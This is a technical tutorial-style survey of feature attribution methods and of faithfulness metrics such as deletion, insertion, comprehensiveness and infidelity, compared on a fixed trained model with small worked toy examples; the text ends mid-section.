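# Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods on a Fixed Trained Model

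## What is compared when the model is held fixed?

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of machine learning models. A method takes a trained model and one input, and returns a score for how much each feature of that input contributed to the prediction. This list of scores is called an *attribution*. The features may be pixels, words or the columns of a medical record. Dozens of attribution methods exist, and two of them often give quite different scores for the same prediction, so researchers need ways to compare them. They usually train a model once, keep its parameters unchanged, run every method on it and measure the results. A model that stays the same for every method is called a *fixed model*.

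### The model score and the reference value

An attribution explains a number, but many models output something else, such as a label. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) therefore distinguishes the model from its *score* $s(x)$, a single number that rises with the model's support for the output being explained. For a classifier, $s$ is usually the probability of the predicted class or its logit, the raw number the network computes before converting its outputs into probabilities. The class stays the same when the input changes. If the model labelled a photo "dog", $s$ still measures support for "dog" on an altered photo that the model would label "cat".

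Here is a model whose score anyone can work out by hand:

$$s(x) = 4x_1 + 2x_2x_3$$

The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), where the score is 6. Feature $x_1$ adds 4 regardless of the values of the other two. Features $x_2$ and $x_3$ together add 2, but if either is 0, they add nothing. Such a joint effect is called an *interaction*.

Most methods measure a feature's contribution by comparing the model's score with what it would be without that feature. Few models can run with part of the input missing, so in practice removing a feature means replacing it with something else. The substitute is called the *reference value*, or *baseline* in many papers. It can be zero, the feature's average, a blurred patch of an image or a mask token in a text. Some substitutes remove more than others. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) points out that blurring leaves large soft shapes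 such as mountains recognisable. The paper describes 26 explanation methods by how each one removes features, which output it examines and how it condenses the effects into scores.

Their catalogue also includes methods that average the score over many substitutes, and averaging can change the result completely. Suppose $x_2$ and $x_3$ are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half.

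- Setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the score from 6 to 4, a drop of 2.
- Averaging over all the values that $x_2$ takes in the data gives a score of 5, a drop of 1.
- Averaging only over the values that $x_2$ takes when $x_3$ is 1 changes nothing, because $x_2$ is then always 1. The drop is 0.

The three cases use the same model and differ only in what "without $x_2$" means. From here on, the reference value is 0 for every feature.

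The choice between probability and logit also matters. If the example's score is a logit in a two-class problem, removing $x_1$ lowers it from 6 to 2 and removing $x_2$ lowers it from 6 to 4, so $x_1$ counts for twice as much. In probabilities, the same removals lower the output from 0.998 to 0.881 and 0.982 respectively, so $x_1$ counts for about seven and a half times as much. The book *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that, for methods that fit a linear explanation, logits suit the fit better because they can take any value, but they are further removed from the model's final decision.

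### How the main methods compute their scores

Occlusion, the simplest method, replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, with the reference value and records how far the score falls. In the example, the score falls by 4 without $x_1$, by 2 without $x_2$ and by 2 without $x_3$, so the occlusion attribution is (4, 2, 2).

Gradient methods do not require removing features. The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the score changes as that feature changes slightly, and a single backward pass through a neural network computes the gradients for all features. Some methods use the gradient directly as the attribution, and others multiply it by the feature's value. At (1, 1, 1), both again give (4, 2, 2), which matches occlusion only because this score is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed.

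Curved functions cause trouble, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show with a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so $x$ gets no credit for an output that depends on nothing else. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature travels:

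$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the one-variable case, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives the correct attribution of 1. In the three-feature example, every feature equals $\alpha$ at the point $\alpha$ along the line. The gradient for $x_1$ is 4 throughout. The gradient for $x_2$ is $2x_3 = 2\alpha$, which averages to 1, and the same holds for $x_3$ by symmetry. Integrated Gradients therefore gives (4, 1, 1). These attributions add up to 6, the difference between the model's scores at the input and at the reference. This property, called *completeness*, holds for any well-behaved model.

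Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For feature attribution, the features are switched one at a time from their reference values to their actual values, and a feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all possible orders. Three features have six orders. Feature $x_1$ adds 4 in every order. Feature $x_2$ adds 2 in the three orders where $x_3$ has already been switched and 0 in the other three, so its average is 1. The result is again (4, 1, 1).

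Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP family of methods on this idea. SHAP scores a partial input by the model's expected output given the features that are present. The usual implementation approximates this expectation by averaging over background data. Because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature, exact computation soon becomes impractical. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about twenty features. Beyond that, general-purpose methods rely on sampling.

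*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of the input. LIME switches off random subsets of features, runs the model on each altered input and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to altered inputs close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution. For the three-feature example, a linear fit to all eight on/off combinations with equal weights gives (4, 1, 1). As the weight shifts towards combinations with few features off, the coefficients of $x_2$ and $x_3$ rise towards 2. The user chooses the width of the neighbourhood, and in this example that choice can move LIME from the Shapley result to the occlusion result. Lundberg and Lee found the weighting for which a regression of this type recovers the Shapley values, and named the resulting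 method Kernel SHAP.

The other two families use the internals of a neural network, so a formula alone does not determine their output for the example. Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which turn an image into stacks of small maps, each showing where some visual pattern occurs. As *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes it, the method computes the gradients of a class score with respect to the maps in the last convolutional layer, weights each map by its average gradient, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. The result, enlarged to the size of the image, is a coarse heat map of the regions that favoured the class. Its values do not generally add up to the score.

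Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards through the network to the input. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions under the basic rule, and the total stays constant from layer to layer. DeepLIFT, a related method, distributes the difference from a reference input in a similar way. Sundararajan and colleagues show that either method can give different attributions for two networks that compute exactly the same function. For these methods, a fixed model must therefore mean the same network with the same parameters, not just the same input-output behaviour.

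### Why two reasonable methods already differ

The table lists the attributions for the example, along with one that is wrong on purpose.

| Attribution | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Shapley values | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Deliberately poor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The first three methods agree on $x_1$, which acts alone, but differ on the product $2x_2x_3$. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, prove that fourteen methods all divide up the effects of single features and the interactions between features, and differ only in the shares they assign. Occlusion credits every feature in an interaction with the whole interaction, which is why its scores add up to 8. Shapley values split each interaction equally, while Integrated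 Gradients splits it according to the power to which each feature appears. The two agree in the table because $x_2$ and $x_3$ appear to the same power. With $x_2^2x_3$ in place of $x_2x_3$, Integrated Gradients would give two thirds to $x_2$ and one third to $x_3$, while Shapley values would still give each a half. Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker example, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with input (1, 3) and reference (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values divide it evenly. They comment that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

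Deng and colleagues are more critical of occlusion. They require the shares of an interaction to add up to the whole interaction, which Integrated Gradients and Shapley values satisfy and occlusion does not. This requirement is reasonable for attributions meant to divide the 6 points among the features, but it doesn't suit someone who wants to know what happens when $x_2$ alone is removed. Removing $x_2$ lowers the model's score by 2, which equals its occlusion attribution and is twice its Shapley value. Removing $x_2$ and $x_3$ together also lowers the score by 2, which equals the sum of their Shapley values, while their occlusion attributions sum to 4. No set of three attributions can match all of these removals, since $x_2$ and $x_3$ would each need a value of 2 and would also need to sum to 2.

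The reference value also changes how the attribution is split among the features. Sarpong and Commey make this point with a two-feature product, and it applies here too. With a reference value of 1 for $x_2$ and 0 for the others, $x_2$ stays constant along the line, and Integrated Gradients returns (4, 0, 2) for the same model and the same prediction.

None of this justifies the attribution in the last row, (1, 2, 3). It gives $x_1$, the most important feature, the lowest score, and it scores $x_2$ and $x_3$ differently although they play identical roles. Yet its scores sum to 6, so a test that checked only the total would accept it and reject occlusion.

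### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two standards that earlier work often conflated. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does on the input. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation looks to people, regardless of whether it is faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility is also independent of whether the model was right.

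Suppose $x_1$ in the example is a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray and $x_3$ is a shadow on the lung. A doctor would probably find (1, 2, 3) more sensible than (4, 1, 1), although the model relies mostly on the label. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of it. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because the judge will act on it.

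An odd-looking attribution can also reveal a real fault in the model, and finding such faults is one of the main reasons to use attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The highest-scoring words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class. Human raters might well have given that attribution a low score.

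Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of faithfulness tests. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The same objection applies to human-made answer keys, such as boxes that annotators draw around the object in a photo. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf. The leaf lies outside any box around the butterfly, but the network may have used it. Nor does it prove that explanations are faithful if users perform better with them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though every explanation would be false.

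Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so all measures of faithfulness are proxies that rest on assumptions, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, tests of heat maps rely on the strong assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. The term $2x_2x_3$ breaks that assumption even in a very small model. They conclude that explanations will probably never be perfectly faithful, and that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness instead. The three-feature example supports this view, since (4, 2, 2) and (4, 1, 1) both misstate the effects of some removals but are far closer to the model than (1, 2, 3).

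*Stability* is how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that different papers call this property "robustness", "stability" or even "fidelity", and treats it as separate from faithfulness. The separation makes sense because a method that returned (1, 2, 3) for every input would be perfectly stable but worthless. Jacovi and Goldberg note that many researchers treat a change in the explanation as a sign of unfaithfulness when the input and output hardly change. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a model can reach nearly the same output through a different computation. Some instability also comes from the model itself, since the slope of its score may change sharply near the input.

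### Why the model stays frozen

When an attribution looks wrong, the fault may lie with the method or with the model. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that distinguished the two, so they turned to mathematical requirements instead. A more modest approach is to hold the model fixed, which gives every method the same model to explain but does not show whether that model is any good.

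If two methods run on different models, a difference between the models can look like a difference between the methods. Suppose a second model's score is $2x_1 + x_2x_3$, half that of the first. One method runs on the first model and another on the second, and both produce the same ranking, with $x_1$ at the top. Removing $x_1$ lowers the score by 4 points in the first model and 2 in the second, so the first method appears twice as good. This apparent advantage disappears if both methods run on one model, with the same score and the same inputs. Any remaining difference comes from the methods and the metric.

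Attribution methods have to be compared together with their settings. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two attributions is informative about the model only if both use the same reference and the same way of removing features. Integrated Gradients with a black reference image and SHAP with averages over a data set differ in at least two respects, so comparing them cannot show which difference caused a gap in their results. LIME and Kernel SHAP also draw random samples, so two runs of the same method on the same prediction can differ slightly. Shanklin and colleagues restrict their analysis to tests that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. They set apart procedures that remove features and then retrain, because retraining produces another model.

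All the methods above are *per-input methods*, which compute each attribution from scratch using the fixed model. Some other methods, such as L2X and INVASE, first train a separate network to select the important features, so their results depend on that training as well as on the model.

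## Does removing the top-ranked features change the prediction?

If a model relies on a feature, removing that feature should change the model's score. Most faithfulness metrics for a fixed model build on this idea. They use the attribution only to rank the features, then remove them in that order and record how the score changes.

### From a ranking to a curve

The basic procedure has four steps:

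1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature with its reference value, run the model and record the score.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until no features remain or the count reaches a set limit.
4. Summarise the recorded scores in one number, usually an average or an area.

The earlier three-feature model, $s(x) = 4x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, has a score of 6 at the input (1, 1, 1), and the reference value is 0 for every feature. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all rank $x_1$ first and tie the other two. A better ranking makes the score fall sooner as features are removed. Removing $x_1$ lowers the score to 2, removing $x_2$ as well lowers it to 0, and removing $x_3$ changes nothing more, so the curve is 6, 2, 0, 0. The deliberately poor attribution, (1, 2, 3), reverses this order and produces the curve 6, 4, 4, 0.

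Bach and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, ran an early version of this test, called *pixel flipping*, on handwritten digits. Flipping a pixel changed it from white (−1) to black (1) or the reverse. On about 2,000 images of threes and fours, flipping the pixels with the highest attributions first made the score for the correct digit drop sharply, while starting with those near zero lowered it only slowly. Some of the highest attributions fell on blank background, and flipping those pixels turned threes into eights. The network evidently used the gap on the left of a 3, but comparing the attributions with the digit's outline would have counted the high attributions there as errors.

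Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs and summarised it as the *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC. Let $x^{(k)}$ be the input after the first $k$ removals and $L$ the total number of removals. Then

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big(s(x^{(0)}) - s(x^{(k)})\big)\right\rangle$$

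where the angle brackets stand for the average over all test images. Higher is better. The term for $k=0$ is always zero but still counts in the divisor, so the example gives (0 + 4 + 6 + 6)/4 = 4 for the good ranking and (0 + 2 + 2 + 6)/4 = 2.5 for the reverse.

In their experiments, each removal replaced a 9 × 9 square of pixels with random values, and they stopped after 100 squares, or about 16% of the image. They also removed squares in random order, an essential baseline because destroying parts of a photo tends to lower the score whatever the order. On 5,040 images from each of three data sets, layer-wise relevance propagation had the largest area. Attributions based on plain gradients did worse than random order on one of the three, a set of scene photographs that differed from the classifier's training data.

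A single number can hide the shape of the curve. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes a test in which the score initially fell by far the fastest with Integrated Gradients, but the curve then levelled off. After 10% of its pixels were removed, one photo of a dog looked almost intact but had lost most of its score. A comparison that stops at 10% would therefore favour Integrated Gradients more than one that runs to the end.

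### Deletion and insertion

The most widely used pair of summaries comes from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. *Deletion* measures the area under the removal curve, so lower is better. *Insertion* starts from an input with its content removed, restores the features in order of importance and measures the area under the rising curve, so higher is better. If $R_k$ is the set of the top $k$ features out of $d$, $x_{\setminus R_k}$ the input without them and $x_{R_k}$ the input with only them, simple versions of the two are

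$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} s(x_{\setminus R_k}), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} s(x_{R_k})$$

For the ranking $x_1, x_2, x_3$, deletion is (2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.67 and insertion is (4 + 4 + 6)/3 = 4.67. For the reverse ranking, deletion is (4 + 4 + 0)/3 = 2.67 and insertion is (0 + 2 + 6)/3 = 2.67. The averages over all six orders are 1.56 for deletion and 3.56 for insertion, so the reverse ranking does worse than chance on both.

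Many implementations join the points with straight lines and measure the area underneath. This changes the deletion scores to 1.67 and 3.67, but they are still 2 apart. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) explain in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that the two formulas differ only by a term that depends on the ends of the curve, which are the same for every ranking.

Petsiuk and colleagues used the tests to evaluate their own attribution method, RISE. RISE runs the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and averages the masks, giving more weight to masks that left the score high. On ImageNet photos classified with ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE did better on both tests, but it builds its attributions by masking pixels and recording scores, which is close to what the tests do.

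*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) treats deletion, insertion and similar tests on text as variations of pixel flipping that share its flaws, including the assumption that features contribute independently.

### Scoring one selected set

An explanation of a text classifier is often just a selection of words, called a *rationale*, with no order among them. For such cases, DeYoung and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models, proposed two metrics based on a single set $R$:

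$$\mathrm{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R)$$

Here $s$ is the probability of the predicted class. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in $s$ after removing the selected words, and higher is better. *Sufficiency* is the drop in $s$ after removing everything else, and lower is better. Because a large sufficiency value means that the selection is insufficient, "sufficiency loss" is a clearer name. To apply the metrics to attributions, one selects the features with the highest scores. In the example, selecting $x_1$ gives a comprehensiveness of 4 and a sufficiency loss of 2. Selecting $x_3$, the feature ranked highest by the poor attribution, gives 2 and 6.

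The result depends on how many words the set contains, so ERASER also reports averages over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and calls these averages AOPC too. On movie reviews, LIME scored 0.187 on comprehensiveness and 0.093 on sufficiency loss, against 0.058 and 0.330 for random scores. Another task in the benchmark used reports of medical trials. There, attention weights, which the network uses to combine information from different words, agreed far better than LIME or gradients did with the passages that human annotators had marked. This made them plausible, but their comprehensiveness was −0.002, practically the same as for random scores, so this test found no sign that they were faithful.

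Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for tabular data, replace removal with a small disturbance. The *prediction gap on important features* (PGI) adds a little random noise to the top $k$ features, and the *prediction gap on unimportant features* (PGU) adds it to all the others:

$$\mathrm{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}\,\big|s(x) - s(x + \varepsilon_{R_k})\big|, \qquad \mathrm{PGU}_k = \mathbb{E}\,\big|s(x) - s(x + \varepsilon_{\setminus R_k})\big|$$

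The noise $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian, and the subscript shows which features it affects. A good ranking has a high PGI and a low PGU. OpenXAI reports the area under each metric's curve over all values of $k$.

These metrics resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency loss, but adding noise measures how sensitive the model is near the input, whereas removing a feature measures how much its present value contributes compared with the reference. OpenXAI's results for a logistic regression model on credit data illustrate the difference. Plain gradients scored 0.076 on PGI and SHAP only 0.045, barely above the 0.039 of random scores. In logistic regression, how much noise in a feature moves the prediction depends on the feature's coefficient, and gradients rank features by that coefficient. SHAP scores also depend on how far the feature's value is from its average. A feature with a large coefficient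 but an average value gets a low SHAP score, although adding noise to it moves the prediction a lot. The low PGI therefore doesn't show that SHAP misrepresents the model.

The table collects the results for the example. For PGI and PGU, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Metric | Better if | Ranking $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | Ranking $x_3, x_2, x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, all three removals | higher | 4 | 2.5 |
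| Deletion | lower | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Insertion | higher | 4.67 | 2.67 |
| Comprehensiveness, top feature | higher | 4 | 2 |
| Sufficiency loss, top feature | lower | 2 | 6 |
| PGI, top feature | higher | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| PGU, top feature | lower | 0.23 | 0.36 |

### Signs and directions

Papers differ on whether to keep the sign of the change in probability. ERASER keeps it, so comprehensiveness can be negative. Suppose removing the selected words raises the probability of the predicted class from 0.6 to 0.9. Comprehensiveness is then −0.3, a bad result, because the words were evidence against the prediction. Subhash and colleagues write both ERASER metrics with absolute values, so the same selection scores 0.3, as if it had supported the prediction.

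The sign also matters for sufficiency. In ERASER, LIME had a sufficiency loss of −0.154 for one classifier that answered yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. This means that, on average, the model gave its answer a higher probability when given only the selected words than when given the whole passage. Under ERASER's convention, this score is better than a perfect match, but with absolute values it would be an error.

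Similar metrics can also differ in whether higher or lower values are better, which can mislead readers. Subhash and colleagues list a metric called "necessity-ordering" that tests the same thing as comprehensiveness, but it averages the score that remains after features are removed, so lower is better.

Negative attributions cause a related problem when a method ranks features by absolute size. A feature that strongly lowers the score may rank near the top, and removing it raises the score, so the deletion curve looks poor even if the attribution is right. Ranking by signed value avoids this. Hama and colleagues rank this way for regression, where the output is a quantity such as a house price and neither end of the curve has to be near zero. They measure the area between the curve and a straight line joining its ends.

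### Why two different attributions get the same result

The attributions (4, 2, 2) and (4, 1, 1) score the same on every metric in the table. Both rank $x_1$ first and tie $x_2$ with $x_3$, and because $x_2$ and $x_3$ play identical roles in the model, either way of breaking the tie gives the same result. The attribution (4, 3.9, 3.9) would also score the same, although it gives the three features nearly equal importance.

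The test uses attribution scores only to order the features for removal, so it cannot show whether $x_2$ should get credit for the whole interaction, as occlusion gives it, or half, as Shapley values do. At a single $k$, comprehensiveness, sufficiency, PGI and PGU don't even use the full order, because they depend only on which features are in the top $k$.

### Needed features and sufficient features

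Deletion and comprehensiveness test whether the prediction needs the top features, by checking if the score falls without them. Insertion and sufficiency test whether those features are enough on their own, by checking if the score holds up without the others. A feature that passes one kind of test can still fail the other.

In the example, $x_2$ is necessary for the joint effect $2x_2x_3$ but not sufficient, since $x_2$ alone produces a score of 0. Redundant features are each sufficient but not necessary. If a film review uses the word "awful" twice, a classifier may make the same prediction with either one removed, because the other is enough.

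A second small model shows how redundancy separates the metrics:

$$s = 4\max(a, b) + 3c$$

With all three features at 1, the score is 7. Features $a$ and $b$ are interchangeable, and either one secures the 4 points. If one method selects $a$ as the top feature and another selects $c$, the metrics disagree about which is better:

- Removing $a$ changes nothing and removing $c$ costs 3 points, so comprehensiveness favours $c$.
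- Keeping only $a$ leaves 4 points and keeping only $c$ leaves 3, so sufficiency favours $a$.

Both answers are valid. Someone who wants to change the prediction by altering one feature should look at $c$, while someone who wants the strongest single piece of evidence should look at $a$ or $b$. Shanklin and colleagues call two measures of faithfulness *rank-non-equivalent* if the measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, and they prove that this is true of comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

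According to Subhash and colleagues, testing whether features are needed detects false positives, which are unimportant features that the explanation includes. Testing whether they suffice detects false negatives, the important features that it leaves out. Which error matters more depends on the use. A loan applicant who acts on a listed feature needs the decision to change, so false positives matter more. A scientist who studies a model of protein interactions can discard false leads but would not want to miss a real one.

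Redundant features can make this test misleading. In the second model, removing $a$ alone has no effect, so $a$ looks like a false positive even though the model uses it. The prediction changes by 4 points only when $a$ and $b$ are removed together. Small selections are most affected because they often include one copy but not the other.

### Why the order of removal favours different methods

Features can also be removed in the reverse order, starting with the least important. With a good ranking, the score then stays high for as long as possible. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) uses the common abbreviations MoRF ("most relevant first") and LeRF ("least relevant first").

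Removing features in LeRF order is the reverse of inserting them with the most relevant first. Removing $x_3$, then $x_2$, then $x_1$ leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$, then $x_1$ alone, then nothing. Inserting $x_1$, then $x_2$, then $x_3$ produces the same inputs in the opposite order, so the two curves are mirror images if both tests use the same reference value. The match is not exact in the tests of Petsiuk and colleagues because they delete pixels by setting them to a constant value but start insertion from a blurred image.

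MoRF and LeRF can favour different rankings because a joint effect needs all of its features, so removing any one of them destroys it. An example is a model with two joint effects, $s = 3ab + 2cd$, where all four features equal 1.

| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c, d$ | 1 | 2.75 |
| $a, c, b, d$ | 0.5 | 2 |

The second ranking scores better on deletion because removing its first two features breaks both pairs, while the first scores better on insertion because it completes the stronger pair early. Occlusion and Shapley values both produce the first ranking, apart from ties. To do best on deletion, an attribution would have to rank $a$ first and $b$ below $c$, although $a$ and $b$ play identical roles in the model. In this case, a method scores better on deletion by picking out weak points, even though it then describes the model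 less evenly.

Image models show a similar pattern. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion favours sharply focused attributions, while insertion favours more spread-out ones, which restore useful secondary information early. With the same method and model, computing attributions on a finer grid improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340.

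The choice of test can also change which method ranks first. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) compared methods on 100 images from ImageNet. RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50, against 0.28 for a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. On deletion, where lower is better, that variant ranked first with 0.014, and RISE scored 0.044.

*Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion to insertion, arguing that deletion starts from the original image and examines inputs close to it, while insertion starts from an artificial image. This argument has some force for the early steps, but it weakens as deletion continues, since a complete run removes all of the image's content. The preference is also not neutral, because the paper's own attribution method does best on deletion.

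Hama and colleagues explain that if a model simply adds up separate effects, one ranking is best for both insertion and deletion, and Shapley values produce it. The same holds for logistic regression, whose output is an increasing function of such a sum. It is not guaranteed when features interact. Their example amounts to the score $3a + 2b + c - 1.5ab$, in which $a$ and $b$ partly duplicate each other. With all features at 1, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, so the Shapley ranking is $a, b, c$. Its insertion score is 3.67, but the ranking $a, c, b$ reaches 3.83, because once $a$ is present, $c$ adds 1 point and $b$ only half a point. On deletion, where lower is better, the Shapley ranking scores 1.33 and the other 1.67, because once $a$ is gone, removing $b$ lowers the score by 2 points and removing $c$ by only 1.

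Shapley values average a feature's effect over every possible order of features, while a removal curve follows a single order. Hama and colleagues conclude that neither is wrong when they disagree, and that each can reasonably serve as a proxy for the other. In their experiments on house prices and particle physics data, Kernel SHAP had the best overall results, although nothing guaranteed that it would, and Integrated Gradients came close with much less computation.

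## Do the scores predict how much the output changes?

Removal curves use only the order of the scores, which is why (4, 2, 2), (4, 1, 1) and even (4, 3.9, 3.9) come out equal on them. Another group of metrics treats the scores as predictions. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a score of 1 each, removing both should lower the model's score by 2. Let $\phi_i$ be the attribution score of feature $i$. For a set $S$ of removed features, the predicted drop $\phi(S)$ and the actual drop $\Delta(S)$ are

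$$\phi(S) = \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i, \qquad \Delta(S) = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus S})$$

The three features of $s(x) = 4x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ form seven non-empty sets. The table compares the two drops for the occlusion attribution, (4, 2, 2), and the Shapley attribution, (4, 1, 1).

| Removed | Actual drop | Predicted by (4, 2, 2) | Squared error | Predicted by (4, 1, 1) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
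| $x_1$ | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_3$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| all three | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| *Mean, single features* | | | **0** | | **2/3** |
| *Mean, all seven sets* | | | **8/7** | | **4/7** |

Most metrics in this group differ only in which rows they use and how they compare the predicted drops with the actual ones.

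### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed the average squared error, which they call *infidelity*:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (s(x) - s(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change subtracted from the input, and lower values of the metric are better. When a set of features is removed, $I$ equals the distance from the reference value for those features and 0 for the rest. In the example that distance is always 1, so $I^{\top}\phi$ is the sum of the removed features' scores.

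The last two rows of the table give infidelities, and they rank occlusion and the Shapley attribution in opposite orders. If the test removes one feature at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley attribution 2/3. If it removes each of the seven sets equally often, occlusion has 8/7 and the Shapley attribution 4/7. Occlusion mispredicts the change in output only when the test removes $x_2$ and $x_3$ together, and the Shapley attribution only when it removes exactly one of them. The deliberately poor attribution, (1, 2, 3), has the highest infidelity in both tests, with 10/3 and 32/7.

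Infidelity can be measured without removing anything from the input. *FRInGe* (2026) estimates it by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each image 50 times. In the example, noise of that size gives an infidelity of about 0.0000006 for (4, 2, 2) and 0.0008 for (4, 1, 1). This close to the input, the model is almost linear, with slopes of 4, 2 and 2, so the test again favours (4, 2, 2). However, like PGI, such a test measures sensitivity near the input.

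It is easy to get the units wrong here. The formula multiplies each score by the size of the change, so it needs scores per unit of the feature, such as gradients. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are already in points of the model's score. Suppose a feature has the value 10 and adds 0.4 points per unit. Setting it to 0 lowers the model's score by 4, so its gradient is 0.4 and its occlusion score is 4. Using the occlusion score in the formula would predict a drop of 40. One has to either divide such scores by the feature's distance from the reference first or leave out the multiplication. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing the two kinds of attribution separately.

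### Metrics based on correlation

An older approach sets an exact requirement. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines an attribution as satisfying *sensitivity-n* if $\phi(S) = \Delta(S)$ for every set of $n$ features. In the example, (4, 2, 2) satisfies it for $n = 1$ and (4, 1, 1) for $n = 3$, but neither satisfies it for $n = 2$. The paper proves that none of the methods it examines, including occlusion and Integrated Gradients, can satisfy it for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot capture interactions between features.

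Because the scores can't predict every drop in output perfectly, Ancona and colleagues measured the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual drops. They drew 100 random sets of features of each size, from single features up to about 80% of the input, and averaged the results over a thousand inputs per data set. Occlusion did best on small sets, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were preferable for larger sets. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all methods scored nearly the same because the network was almost linear.

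*Faithfulness correlation*, from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, is the same calculation at one chosen set size:

$$\mathrm{FC}_n(\phi) = \operatorname*{corr}_{|S| = n}\big(\phi(S),\, \Delta(S)\big)$$

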